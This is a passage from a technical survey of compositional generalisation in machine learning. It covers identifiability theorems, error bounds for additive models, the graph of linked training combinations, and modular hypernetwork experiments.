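Other composition functions lose information in other ways. If the components are an object's shape and rotation, rotating a circle changes nothing, so each angle must also occur with another shape. A microphone that records two sounds at once cuts off everything above a certain loudness, so each sound must also occur while the other is quiet.

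Sufficient support also requires the training set to include small variations in each component while the others stay fixed. A single curve through the latent space does not provide these. Suppose f is additive and training covers only combinations with z₁ = z₂ = t. The data then determine only the sum φ₁(t) + φ₂(t), so adding any function g to φ₁ and subtracting it from φ₂ leaves the fit unchanged. At a new combination (s, t), however, this changes the output by g(s) − g(t).

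### From derivatives back to functions

Because C is known, it is enough to prove that the model has the right component functions for all values seen in training. Under component coverage, these functions are also right for new combinations, since each φ_k depends only on its own component.

The proof begins with the chain rule:

∂f/∂z_k = (∂C/∂φ_k) · (∂φ_k/∂z_k)

The training data determine the left-hand side. If the shapes were added together, ∂C/∂φ_k would be the identity matrix, and one could read the derivative of φ_k directly from the derivative of f. With occlusion, the columns of ∂C/∂φ_k for hidden pixels are zero, so a single image does not determine how those pixels change.

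However, ∂φ_k/∂z_k depends only on z_k, so it is the same for every combination in P′. Adding up the equations for these combinations gives

Σ ∂f/∂z_k (p) = [Σ ∂C/∂φ_k (φ(p))] · ∂φ_k/∂z_k

By the rank condition, this has only one solution for ∂φ_k/∂z_k. The solution depends on φ itself, which gives a differential equation for φ. Integrating it from the shared point p⁰, one latent variable at a time, recovers φ. The learned functions satisfy the same equation and start from the same values, so they are identical to the true ones. These steps are needed only for the proof, and the learner just fits the training outputs.

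The argument has two weak points. First, integration needs a connected path through the training support, but the theorem does not assume one. Without it, the offset between separate groups of examples can be undetermined. Second, if P′ contains several combinations, the matrix in brackets depends on the intermediate results for all of them, but the proof treats it as depending on φ at a single point, without justification.

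Wiedemer and colleagues call the shared initial point a technicality. Their trained models generalised without it, and they suspect that a consistency condition could replace it. Additive functions do not need it, because moving a constant from one term to another leaves the sum unchanged. But one cannot drop it for every C. Let z₁ and z₂ range from 0 to 2, let φ₁(z₁) = z₁ and φ₂(z₂) = z₂, and let

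C(a, b) = a + b + max(0, a − 1)² · max(0, b − 1)²

The last term is zero unless a and b both exceed 1. Suppose training covers all combinations in which at least one latent variable is below 0.5. A model with φ̂₁(z₁) = z₁ + 0.5 and φ̂₂(z₂) = z₂ − 0.5 fits all of them exactly and satisfies the other three assumptions. At (2, 2), the true output is 5, but the model outputs about 4.56.

### The sprite experiments

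Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on the images of two sprites described earlier. Their compositional model uses one network per sprite to draw that sprite on a 64 × 64 pixel canvas, and a fixed function to combine the canvases. The monolithic network, which is the ordinary network that failed on new pairs, has about as many parameters. Each training set had 100,000 images, and the scores are averages over five random seeds.

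| Training combinations | Model | R² on combinations of the training kind | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Crossed slices | monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Crossed slices | compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Diagonal band, width 0.4 | compositional | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Diagonal band, width 0.2 | compositional | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Diagonal band, width 0.1 | compositional | 0.867 | 0.589 |
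| Crossed slices with a gap | compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Crossed slices | compositional, with opacity | 0.984 | 0.979 |

The crossed slices include two base forms of the front sprite, because a single form would always hide the same pixels of the sprite behind it. On these slices, the compositional model did almost as well on all combinations as on the kind it was trained on.

A diagonal band of width 0.2 is just wide enough for two of the smallest sprites to appear side by side without overlapping. At half that width, some pixels of the back sprite are never visible, and the score fell to 0.589, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across seeds. The gap removed horizontal positions between 0.14 and 0.46 for one sprite. The average score was still fairly high at 0.895, but the model failed exactly at the missing positions.

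The model's composition function was only an approximation of the true one. Real occlusion works like a switch, which is hard to train by gradient descent, so the model used a smooth version:

x = σ(x̃₁) · x̃₁ + σ(−x̃₁) · x̃₂

Here x̃₁ and x̃₂ are the front and back canvases, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. To show a brightness of 1 over black, a front pixel needs a value of about 1.28, which still leaves the pixel behind it with a weight of about 0.22. So the model generalised even though its C did not exactly match the generator's. The smooth function never hides a back pixel completely, so the rank condition would hold for the back sprite even in the narrow band. The model fails there because hidden pixels do not affect the training images.

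The last row of the table shows that sufficient support is not necessary for generalisation. In this version, each canvas also stores an opacity for every pixel, and the composition function is alpha compositing, the standard way of layering partly transparent images. The colour of a fully transparent pixel has no effect on the output, so the Jacobian has columns of zeros and no training set can satisfy the rank condition. Yet the model scored 0.979 on all combinations, with less than half the mean squared error of the smooth version. This is probably because the colour of a transparent pixel does not affect new combinations either, so the data can determine f, which is all that generalisation requires, while leaving part of φ undetermined.

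In another experiment, the components were the rotation, colour and blur of a single square. Strong blur turns the square into a round spot, which looks the same at every angle. When the training images showed different rotations only with strong blur, the model learned the colours but not the rotations. Its mean squared error on new, unblurred combinations was 0.0039, compared with 0.0023 when the training images also showed rotations with little blur.

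The results were weaker on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional scenes. Wiedemer and colleagues selected images with three objects and trained on 4,523 in which at least one object was close to a base form. R² was 0.676 on held-out images of the same kind and 0.632 on the remaining combinations. With a gap in the values of one object, the scores were 0.560 and 0.345, though the training set was also smaller. The small drop from 0.676 to 0.632 suggests that the model performed about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. But it did not fit even the familiar ones closely, so the theorem does not apply directly.

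### A bound on the error for additive functions

The theorem requires an exact fit and does not bound the error when the fit is good but inexact. The proof cannot easily be extended to give a bound because it uses derivatives, and a small error in the output can have a large derivative. For example, an output error of 0.01 · sin(10,000z) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can reach 100.

The guarantee for additive functions does not require derivatives. If training covers two crossed slices, three seen values determine each new value, as in the table of lit areas. So if an additive model's error is at most δ on every training combination, its error is at most 3δ on every new combination.

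Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, bound the average error for a wider range of training supports. For a function class F, they define

τ = the largest possible value of E_Q[(f(z) − g(z))²] / E_P[(f(z) − g(z))²], over all f and g in F

If g is the true function, the numerator is the model's mean squared error on the test distribution and the denominator is its error on the training distribution. The test error is then at most τ times the training error. If F contains all bounded functions, τ is the largest ratio of test to training probability, which is infinite when a test combination never occurs in training.

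For functions of the form f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) with discrete components, Dong and Ma prove that

τ ≤ 2r / λ₂

The number r is the largest ratio of test to training probability for any single component value, so it is finite if P has component coverage. λ₂ is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the training probabilities. It equals 1 − ρ, where ρ is the largest correlation in training between any function of z₁ and any function of z₂. If the training examples split into groups that share no component values, ρ is 1, so λ₂ is 0 and the bound is infinite.

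The reason for this formula is that the errors in the two terms, u(z₁) and v(z₂), can cancel in training and add up in the test. Strong cancellation in training is possible only if u and v are strongly correlated there. With any constant split evenly between the two terms,

E_P[(u + v)²] ≥ (1 − ρ) · (E_P[u²] + E_P[v²])

At test time, the errors may reinforce each other, but E_Q[(u + v)²] is at most 2(E_Q[u²] + E_Q[v²]). Each of the two averages on the right involves only one component, so it is at most r times its training value. Combining the inequalities gives the bound.

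In the two-by-two table of lit areas, suppose training visits the three seen cells equally often and the test visits all four. Then ρ is 1/2 and r is 3/2, so τ is at most 6. Its true value is 3, reached when the error is −1 in the base cell and 1 in the other two seen cells. The error in the missing cell is then 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3, so the mean squared error is 1 in training and (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3 in the test. For the L-shape on the five-by-five square, τ is 9 and the bound is 18, so a longer cross gives a weaker guarantee.

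Dong and Ma also allow for a true function that is only approximately additive. Let ε be the mean squared error of the best additive function, averaged over training and test. Then every additive model f satisfies

test error of f ≤ 4τ · (training error of f) + (8τ + 4) · ε

If the enlarged shapes overlap and the missing area is 4 instead of 5, ε is about 0.055. A learner that fits the three seen cells exactly has a training error of 0, so the bound on its test error is about 1.5. Its actual test error is 0.25, because it is wrong by 1 in one cell out of four. The bound is loose, but unlike the theorem about a shared C, it covers a case where the function class is slightly wrong.

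For continuous variables, Dong and Ma prove similar bounds under stronger assumptions. Each of d latent variables must have the same distribution in training and test, and every pair must be jointly normal. Then τ is at most d/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the training correlation matrix. For two variables, the bound is 20 at a correlation of 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. Normal distributions with a correlation below 1 make some combinations extremely rare but leave none out, so these results do not cover combinations that are absent from training. For two multi-dimensional components, the bound is 2/λ_min if the data are normally distributed and the variables within each component are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

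In a simulation of this last case, the true function was additive. An additive pair of networks had a mean squared error of 0.00100 in training conditions and 0.00118 in the test. An unrestricted network large enough to represent the same functions had an error of 0.00105 in training conditions and 0.01235 in the test. Dong and Ma prove that a two-layer network, like the bump function in the previous section, can be zero on the whole training support and arbitrarily large at points away from it.

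Wiedemer and colleagues object that Dong and Ma's results rely on specific distributions and on outputs that are single numbers. The first objection applies to the result for normal distributions, but the discrete theorem holds for any probabilities. The second is not a serious obstacle for images, because one can apply the bound to each pixel separately and add up the errors. The requirement that the components add up is a greater limitation, since it excludes occlusion.

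These bounds start from the training error over the whole distribution, which a finite sample only estimates. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogenous Distribution Shift*, study additive functions learned from noisy samples, where one term is simple and the other complex. They show that

R_test ≤ 2(ν_joint · R_simple + ν_complex · R_train)

R_train and R_test are the training and test mean squared errors of the sum, excluding noise. R_simple is the training error in the simple term, excluding any part that the complex term can correct. ν_joint is the largest ratio of test to training probability over combinations, and ν_complex is the largest such ratio for the complex component alone. If ν_joint is 100, ν_complex is 2, R_train is 0.01 and R_simple is 0.0005, the usual bound, ν_joint · R_train, is 1, while the new one is 0.14. The new bound is smaller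 because the simple term is learned more accurately than the sum.

If a test combination never occurs in training, ν_joint is infinite, so Simchowitz and colleagues also give a version that compares only the errors that functions in the class can make. This ratio can remain finite when some combinations are missing, for the same reason that τ can.

### Where C and the latent variables come from

In practice, someone has to supply C. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that C is approximately known for objects in a scene or instruments in a recording, and that some architectures already build it in. For example, Slot Attention, a widely used model for separating an image into objects, uses alpha compositing to combine the images it decodes for each object.

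Knowing C includes knowing what it does to pairs of intermediate results that never occurred together. In the example with the extra term, the interaction appears only when a and b both exceed 1, which never happens in training, so nobody could infer this C from the training data. For occlusion, we can predict what C does to unseen pairs from knowledge of the physical world, because near objects hide far ones wherever they are. Without such knowledge, assuming that C is known comes close to assuming the generalisation that the guarantee is supposed to establish.

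The true latent variables are easy to obtain from a rendering program but usually require labelling in photographs. Sufficient support is not necessary for a learner that has these variables, since Wiedemer and colleagues' model with opacity succeeded without it. The theorem does not show that the condition is necessary for a learner without them either, so it does not support Wiedemer and colleagues' suggestion that conditions sufficient for the first learner can count as necessary for the second.

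Knowing more about the component functions can reduce the data required. If a model is built so that moving a sprite only shifts its pixels, it may cope with positions missing from training. If the same function draws both sprites, what the model learns about a shape in front also applies when that shape is behind, so the training support can be much smaller.

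## How separate groups of examples must be linked

Even for additive functions, component coverage does not guarantee that the training data determine the outputs for unseen combinations. If the examples fall into groups that share no component values, the data do not show how the groups relate. Adding a single example that links two groups can determine the outputs for many unseen combinations.

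### A table as a graph

Suppose two components have three values each and f(i, j) = g(i) + h(j). Training includes five of the nine cells. The bracketed values are the predictions for the other four.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 3 | (6) | (7) |
| Row 3 | 7 | (10) | (11) |

To see where the predictions come from, draw a graph with one node for each row and one for each column, and join row i to column j if training includes the cell (i, j). The cell (2, 3) is unseen, but there is a path from row 2 to column 1, then to row 1, and then to column 3. Adding the cells along this path with alternating signs gives

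f(2,1) − f(1,1) + f(1,3) = 3 − 2 + 6 = 7

The terms for column 1 and row 1 cancel, which leaves g(2) + h(3). The same calculation works for any cell whose row and column are connected.

A second training set also has five cells and also covers every value:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | (6 − t) |
| Row 2 | 3 | 6 | (7 − t) |
| Row 3 | (7 + t) | (10 + t) | 11 |

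The graph here has two separate parts, one containing the first two rows and columns and the other containing row 3 and column 3. Adding any number t to g(3) and subtracting it from h(3) leaves all five seen cells unchanged but alters the four unseen ones. The same change is possible whenever a graph has separate parts, because every seen cell lies within one part. An unseen cell is therefore identifiable exactly when its row and column are in the same part. In this table, observing any one of the four missing cells would determine t and hence the other three.

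The second training set's one advantage is that it can be used to test whether the table is additive. Its first four cells form a cycle in the graph, so additivity requires their alternating sum to be zero, and 2 − 5 + 6 − 3 = 0. If the cell (2, 2) contained 8 instead of 6, no additive function would fit. The first training set has no cycle, so an additive function fits any five numbers in those cells. This training set determines the whole table but provides no evidence that the table is additive. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves that all linear combinations of cells in which the row and column terms cancel come from cycles in the graph or from repeated measurements of one cell.

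The graph works the same way for tables of products, with ratios in place of differences. *Matrix Completion for the Independence Model* (2014) shows that the seen cells of a table of positive products determine the rest if and only if the graph is connected. Otherwise, the seen cells determine only the cells whose row and column belong to the same connected part of the graph.

*Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) studies a class that contains both cases:

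f(i, j) = g(i) + h(j) + β·g(i)·h(j)

In the table of lit areas at the start of the report, β = 0 gives the additive answer, 5, and β = 1 gives the multiplicative answer, 11. If β is known, a connected graph again determines every cell, as long as no factor 1 + β·g(i) or 1 + β·h(j) is zero. A zero factor would give every cell in its row or column the same value, so a path through the graph could not continue through that row or column.

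### How many cells are enough

Connecting m rows and n columns takes at least m + n − 1 cells. A connected graph with exactly that many is a tree, meaning it has no cycles. With 100 values per component, 100 cells can be enough for component coverage, and 199 are enough to determine all 10,000 if they connect the graph. If cells are drawn at random from an n × n table, it takes on the order of n log n of them to connect the graph with high probability, as *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) notes. For n = 100, n log n is about 460.

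*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives a similar count for networks that represent an image internally as a sum of one vector per concept. It states that two combinations per concept value are enough to generalise to all the others. This works if, for example, each value i of one concept occurs with values i and i + 1 of the other, counting in a circle. However, the combinations in a 4 × 4 table could instead form two separate 2 × 2 blocks. Each value would still occur in two combinations, but the vectors in one block could shift relative to those in the other.

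With three or more components, a connected graph is no longer sufficient. Take three components with values 0 and 1, and suppose that training contains 000, 001 and 110. All three combinations are linked through shared values, but the first two components always change together, so the data cannot separate their effects and f(1,0,0) remains open. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives a criterion that covers any number of components. Encode each combination as a list of zeros and ones that marks which value each component takes. An additive function's value at an unseen combination is identifiable if its list is a weighted sum of the lists for seen combinations, with weights that add up to 1. If training contains 000, 100, 010 and 001, for example, then

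f(1,1,1) = f(1,0,0) + f(0,1,0) + f(0,0,1) − 2·f(0,0,0)

The minimum number of combinations needed still grows slowly. Three components with 100 values each form a million combinations, and 298 well-chosen ones determine an additive function on all of them.

When measurements are noisy, the length of the paths also matters. On a 5 × 5 table, all rows and columns can be connected by nine cells in an L-shape or by nine cells in a staircase between opposite corners. Every unseen cell in the L-shape is the alternating sum of three seen cells, while the most distant cell in the staircase requires all nine. If the measurement errors are independent and equally large, the estimate for that distant cell has three times the variance of an estimate from the L-shape. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) distinguishes a connected graph, which ensures identification, from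 a well-connected one, which makes estimates from limited data reliable.

That work comes from economics, where the rows are workers, the columns are firms and the cells are wages. A worker who changes jobs links two firms. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) explains that if two groups of firms never exchange workers, the data cannot show whether one group pays better or employs people who would earn more anywhere. Economists therefore usually analyse only the largest connected group. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the same reasoning to leaderboards for AI agents, where test results link models, benchmarks and the software that runs the models. It adds that a statistical prior can stabilise weakly linked comparisons but cannot supply evidence for unlinked ones.

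### Two separate squares

The same problem arises with continuous latent variables. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ can each lie in a low range, from 0 to 1, or a high range, from 2 to 3. Training covers two squares, one where both variables are low and one where both are high. The true function is φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂). A model adds a constant a to φ₁ in the high range and subtracts it from φ₂ in the high range. Its errors are

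| | z₂ low | z₂ high |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ low | 0 | −a |
| z₁ high | +a | 0 |

The model is exactly right on both training squares and wrong on both mixed ones. If the outputs are images, *a* can be any image, which one component function adds and the other subtracts.

This example satisfies all four assumptions of Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem from the previous section, and none of them requires the training data to be connected. The shared initial point fixes the offset only in the group that contains it.

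Smoothness does not determine a, because φ̂₁ can rise gradually by a between 1 and 2, where there are no data. If the two ranges met, continuity would force a to be zero. A single example from either mixed square would also determine a, even though the training support would still be in separate pieces. A learner that must also find the components needs more than a link between groups, and Lachapelle and colleagues assume a path-connected support for that case. A support in one piece can also lack links. On the diagonal line z₁ = z₂ from the previous section, every point forms its own group.

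### One linking fact

Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied what happens when a network receives a missing link after it has already learned everything else. The training data are facts of the form "relation x leads from a to b". The model gives each entity a position and each relation a displacement, both vectors of 16 numbers, and training reduces the squared length of

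position of a + displacement of x − position of b

In Rydel's artificial worlds, following relation z always leads to the same place as following x and then y. The displacements should therefore satisfy r_x + r_y = r_z, but the model has to learn this from the facts. A few entities, called anchors, have target coordinates that stop the whole arrangement from drifting.

Each fact or anchor is a linear equation. Together they form a system AE = C, where each row of the matrix E is the vector for one entity or relation. One can also write the law as ℓᵀE = 0, where ℓ has the entries +1 for x, +1 for y, −1 for z and 0 elsewhere. The law is identifiable if it holds for every E that satisfies the training equations. Let P be the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of A. Provided that at least one solution obeys the law, Rydel shows that the law is identifiable if and only if

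ℓ = Pℓ

In other words, it must be possible to derive the law by adding and subtracting multiples of the training equations, as the paths through the table did. If part of ℓ lies outside that space, one can change E in that direction without affecting any training equation, and the changed E violates the law. The criterion can hold even if the data leave other parts of E open. Rydel measures the part of ℓ that the training data leave free by

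ρ = ‖ℓ − Pℓ‖ / ‖ℓ‖

For each cell in the two 3 × 3 tables above, ℓ has the entry +1 for the cell's row and for its column. In the first table, ρ is 0 for every cell. In the second, ρ is about 0.61 for the cell (1, 3). ρ does not bound the prediction error, because t can be arbitrarily large.

One can compute P from the eigenvectors of AᵀA with positive eigenvalues. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the changes that leave every training equation satisfied. For tables, *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) proves that a closely related matrix has as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has connected parts. A connected table has one zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to the harmless shift between g and h. Each additional part adds another zero eigenvalue, and the corresponding changes affect unseen cells.

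In one experiment, Rydel trained networks on 16 chains in which x led from a to b and y led from b to c, plus four z-facts about entirely different entities. The data covered all three relations, but r_z could still change as long as the end points of the four z-facts moved with it. This free direction involves five vectors and the law involves three, so ρ was 1/√15, or about 0.258. Rydel then added one z-fact from the start to the end of a chain, which reduced ρ to zero, and continued training copies of the same networks without the new fact.

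In the test, the network had to apply z to the start of other chains. An answer was correct if the right entity was the closest to the predicted position. Accuracy was measured 2,000 passes through the training data after the new fact was added, and averaged over 200 worlds per depth. At depth N, the matrix E is a product of N matrices, which affects how training proceeds but not which solutions are possible.

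| Depth | Accuracy with the link | Accuracy without it | Median number of passes to reach 90% with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% | 1,850 |
| 2 | 100.0% | 3.2% | 160 |
| 3 | 100.0% | 2.6% | 60 |

The score was lower at depth 1 because learning was slow, not because information was missing, since all the linked networks eventually reached 90 per cent. Without the link, more training barely changed the results. At depth 1, gradient descent leaves the free direction at its initial value, like the weight w₃ in the first section. In deeper networks the free direction can move during training, but the facts still do not determine what its value should be.

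The eigenvalues also predict how fast a network learns an identifiable law. At depth 1, the error along each eigenvector shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. In another experiment, depth-1 networks learned 16 identifiable laws in the same world, with median times ranging from 4,000 to 21,438 passes depending on the law. A network that fails on an unseen combination may therefore lack evidence or only need more training, and Rydel's criterion can distinguish the two cases in advance.

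A third experiment resembled the two squares. The networks learned two 3 × 3 grids of entities with the same relations, but only the first grid had anchors, so the second could shift as a whole. Adding one fact that linked the grids fixed its position. Before the link was added, the networks correctly answered, on average, at most one of 80 other comparisons between the grids. After 30,000 further passes with the link, they answered 77.8, 79.9 and 80.0 correctly at depths 1, 2 and 3, while networks without the link answered fewer than one.

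In 468 of 600 runs, the network got at least one previously learned fact wrong after the link between the grids was introduced, probably because the link moved individual entities out of place before the rest of the grid followed. All but one of these networks recovered by the end of the run.

Rydel's worlds are additive by construction and the networks are linear, so the results do not show how quickly a nonlinear network would use a link. The comparisons between grids also gave the network the number of x-steps and y-steps, so it did not have to find the route itself.

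### Mixing weight modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, found that links are also necessary in a nonlinear setting. They consider a family of tasks, each defined by a small "teacher" network. The teacher has M modules, which are matrices Θ⁽¹⁾, …, Θ⁽ᴹ⁾, and each task mixes some of them into the first-layer weights:

W = z₁Θ⁽¹⁾ + … + z_MΘ⁽ᴹ⁾

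f(x) = aᵀψ(Wx)

Here z contains the task's mixing weights, the function ψ acts on each hidden neuron separately, and a contains the output weights, which all tasks share. The components are the modules' contributions, and a new combination is a task that mixes the modules in a way that did not occur in training.

A "student" of the same form receives the inputs and outputs for each training task, but not z. It learns its own modules and, for each task, the mixing weights ẑ that fit best. Such a model is a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network.

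Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks mix modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6. Every module occurs, but a student that fits all these tasks perfectly may still fail on a mixture of 1 and 6, because no training task combines one of the first three modules with one of the last three. If training also includes mixtures of 3 and 4, the student can solve every mixture.

The order of hidden neurons doesn't affect a network's output. For example, a teacher might have two modules and two hidden neurons, and output the sum of the positive parts of the neurons' inputs. For some input x, module 1 might give the neurons 3 and −1, and module 2 might give them −2 and 2. A student trained on each module only by itself can learn module 2 with its neurons swapped.

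| Task | Teacher's neurons | Teacher's output | Student's neurons | Student's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 3, −1 | 3 | 3, −1 | 3 |
| Module 2 | −2, 2 | 2 | 2, −2 | 2 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 2 | 5, −3 | 5 |

The undetermined quantity here is the order of the neurons in one group of modules relative to another, whereas in the additive table it was an offset.

The theorem states that a student with zero error on the training tasks can achieve zero error on every mixture of the modules. It assumes unlimited data for each task, inputs that cover the whole input space, and three main conditions:

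- Every module occurs in some training task, which is component coverage.
- The training tasks are connected, so one can get from any group of tasks to any other through groups that share a module.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

There are also technical conditions: the mixing weights within each group of tasks must vary enough, the number of modules must not exceed the number of inputs, and the teacher must have no redundant neurons.

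The proof starts with a single task, where two networks of this kind that have the same size and compute the same function must have hidden neurons that match up to order, scale and sign. The order could differ between tasks, but each group has infinitely many tasks and only finitely many possible orders, so one order must fit enough tasks to determine the order for the whole group. If two groups share a module, their orders must agree on it, because no two of its neurons are alike. Following the shared modules from group to group then gives the same order for all tasks.

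Perfect performance on a few tasks per group is also enough. A group that mixes two modules needs three randomly drawn tasks, so the five linked groups in the example need 15. In general, the number of tasks can grow linearly with the number of modules, while the number of possible subsets of modules grows exponentially.

This guarantee is weaker in two ways than those in the previous section. First, the student recovers the modules only up to an invertible linear map, so its two modules could be the sum and the difference of the teacher's two. That is enough to produce every mixture, but the code is not disentangled in the sense used earlier. Second, the theorem guarantees that a suitable ẑ exists, but the student needs examples of the new task to choose it. The learners in the previous section had to produce the output for a new combination without any examples of it.

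Schug and colleagues show with counterexamples that the guarantee fails if any one of the three main conditions is dropped. The example for the third is a teacher with one hidden neuron and three modules, A, B and C, trained on mixtures of A and B and of B and C. These tasks are connected. Yet a student with three neurons can fit them all and compute, for the mixture of all three,

ψ(A + B) + ψ(B + C) − ψ(B)

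where A, B and C now stand for what each module contributes to the neuron's input. The teacher computes ψ(A + B + C). The student's formula is the additive rule from the tables, applied to outputs, whereas the teacher adds the modules before applying ψ. A student with only one neuron cannot express the additive rule, so the limit on size excludes it.

Schug and colleagues ran experiments using teachers with several layers and 256 examples per task for choosing ẑ, and tested on held-out combinations of modules. They compared two hypernetworks with two common methods that have no modules, ANIL and MAML. ANIL learns shared features and a separate output layer for each task, while MAML learns shared initial weights that it adjusts to each task. The table shows percentage accuracy with eight modules. "Single" means that every training task used one module, and "pairs" means that each used one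 or two.

| Method | Familiar tasks, trained on single | New pairs, trained on single | Familiar tasks, trained on pairs | New pairs, trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 66.0 | 56.9 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| MAML | 65.2 | 49.2 | 61.3 | 60.5 |
| Linear hypernetwork | 87.9 | 30.6 | 90.1 | 87.5 |
| Nonlinear hypernetwork | 95.7 | 30.5 | 97.0 | 95.9 |

When trained on single modules, which provide no links, both hypernetworks did worse on new pairs than the methods without modules. With links, they did almost as well on new pairs as on familiar tasks. Part of the difference may come from the number of modules per task, since the hypernetworks also had trouble with mixtures larger than those in training. After training on pairs, the nonlinear hypernetwork scored 77.8 per cent on mixtures of four modules and 33.1 per cent on mixtures of eight.

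Another comparison avoids this problem. Both training sets contained single modules and pairs, in similar numbers, but the pairs linked all eight modules in one set and stayed within two groups of four in the other. Schug and colleagues tested how well a linear function could recover the teacher's mixing weights from the student's on new pairs. Recovery was nearly perfect for the linked set and markedly worse for the separate groups. Leaving one module out of training altogether also reduced the hypernetworks' accuracy, to below that of ANIL and MAML.

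The condition on the student's size mattered less in practice. The hypernetworks in the table had four times as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher, so the theorem does not cover them, yet they generalised well. Some extra capacity helped training reach a low error. In the simpler setting of the theorem, a much larger student recovered the modules less accurately when the training tasks used fixed mixtures, and penalising large weights did not help. When the mixing weights varied continuously, extra size did no visible harm. A large student could still fit the training data with a wrong solution in that case, so Schug and colleagues attribute the good results to an inductive bias in training.

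Further experiments used agents in small grid worlds. In one world, an agent's preferences over coloured objects were the sum of up to three of eight preference modules, and the hypernetworks had to predict the value of each action. Their error on new combinations of modules rose when the training preferences came from separate clusters, even though the number of training combinations was similar. The teacher in this world was not a hypernetwork, so links are needed even when the student differs in form from the process that generates the data.

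## Recovering the components without labels

A learner that sees only unlabelled images has to find the components before it can recombine them. The classical impossibility results rule this out if the generator can be any smooth function, but not for every restricted generator. Three identifiability results restrict how components may interact in the image. One requires each pixel to depend on only one component, another allows the image to be a sum of one image per component, and the third also allows products between components. None assumes that the components are statistically independent, so the position of a cup may depend on the position of a table.

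### One component per pixel

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, assume that no two components ever affect the same pixel at the same time. For a latent vector z, let I_k(z) be the set of pixels that change when component k changes slightly:

I_k(z) = {n : ∂f_n/∂z_k (z) ≠ 0}

The paper assumes that, for every z and every two components j and k, I_j(z) and I_k(z) have no pixel in common. It calls this property compositionality, but the property is much narrower than the definitions discussed earlier.

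The learner's decoder f̂ must have the same property and reconstruct every image. For two balls with heights z₁ and z₂, a short calculation shows why this is enough. Let v be the function that turns the learner's code ẑ into the true heights, so that f̂(ẑ) = f(v(ẑ)). Take a pixel n that responds to ball 1, and hence not to ball 2. The chain rule gives

∂f̂_n/∂ẑ₁ = ∂f_n/∂z₁ · ∂v₁/∂ẑ₁

∂f̂_n/∂ẑ₂ = ∂f_n/∂z₁ · ∂v₁/∂ẑ₂

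Only one code number may affect pixel n, so one of the left-hand sides is zero. Since ∂f_n/∂z₁ is nonzero, either ∂v₁/∂ẑ₁ or ∂v₁/∂ẑ₂ must be zero. The height of ball 1 therefore depends on only one code number, at least locally. The same holds for ball 2, whose height must depend on the other number because v is invertible. A code such as (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) fails because changing either of its numbers moves both balls.

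Components with several latent variables need a second assumption. Suppose that one component consists of two dots with unrelated heights a and b, and another of two dots with heights c and d. A code with the blocks (a, c) and (b, d) still keeps the pixels separate, but it mixes the components. To exclude this, Brady and colleagues require each component to be irreducible. For every division of its pixels into two non-empty sets S₁ and S₂,

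rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂)

where J(S) contains the derivatives of the pixels in S with respect to the component's latent variables. The rank is the number of independent latent changes that those pixels reveal. In the example, each dot's pixels have rank 1 and the two dots together have rank 2, so the inequality fails and the component is really two objects. For a single ball with variable height and size, each half of the picture of the ball typically reveals both variables, and 2 is less than 2 + 2. A component with one latent variable always passes.

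The theorem states that, under these two assumptions, each learned component matches exactly one true component. Its proof is a counting argument. Suppose one learned component generated parts of two objects. The parts of an object depend on shared latent information. If several learned components stored that information, the code would need more latent variables than it has. If it were stored only once, some pixel would depend on two learned components.

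Both requirements on the learner can go into a loss function. Brady and colleagues add a "compositional contrast" to the reconstruction error, which measures how far the decoder is from keeping the pixels separate:

Σ over pixels n, Σ over pairs j < k of ‖∂f̂_n/∂z_j‖ · ‖∂f̂_n/∂z_k‖

This sum is zero only if no pixel responds to two components. Brady and colleagues trained 180 networks on synthetic data with two, three or five independent components, and those that made both the contrast and the reconstruction error small recovered the components. The trend was similar when the components were dependent. They also tested three existing types of model on images of sprites. These models do not penalise the contrast, but recovery still tended to improve as both quantities fell.

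The theorem assumes that every combination of latent values can occur, so there are no unseen combinations to generalise to. It also assumes that each pixel responds to at most one component at a time. Together, these assumptions imply that each pixel belongs to the same component in every picture. Suppose instead that some pixel responds to the triangle when the triangle has the value a, and to the circle when the circle has the value b. While the pixel responds to the triangle, it does not respond to the circle, so changing the circle alone cannot alter that response. The pixel must then still respond to the triangle at the combination (a, b). By the same reasoning, it also responds to the circle there, which contradicts the second assumption.

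Brady and colleagues intend their condition to cover objects that move. But if two objects can each reach the same place, some combination of their positions makes them overlap. The synthetic data avoided this overlap because each component had 20 outputs of its own.

### Sums of images

Lachapelle and colleagues allow two components to affect the same pixel as long as their effects add up. The generator and the decoder are both additive, with one image per component:

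f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

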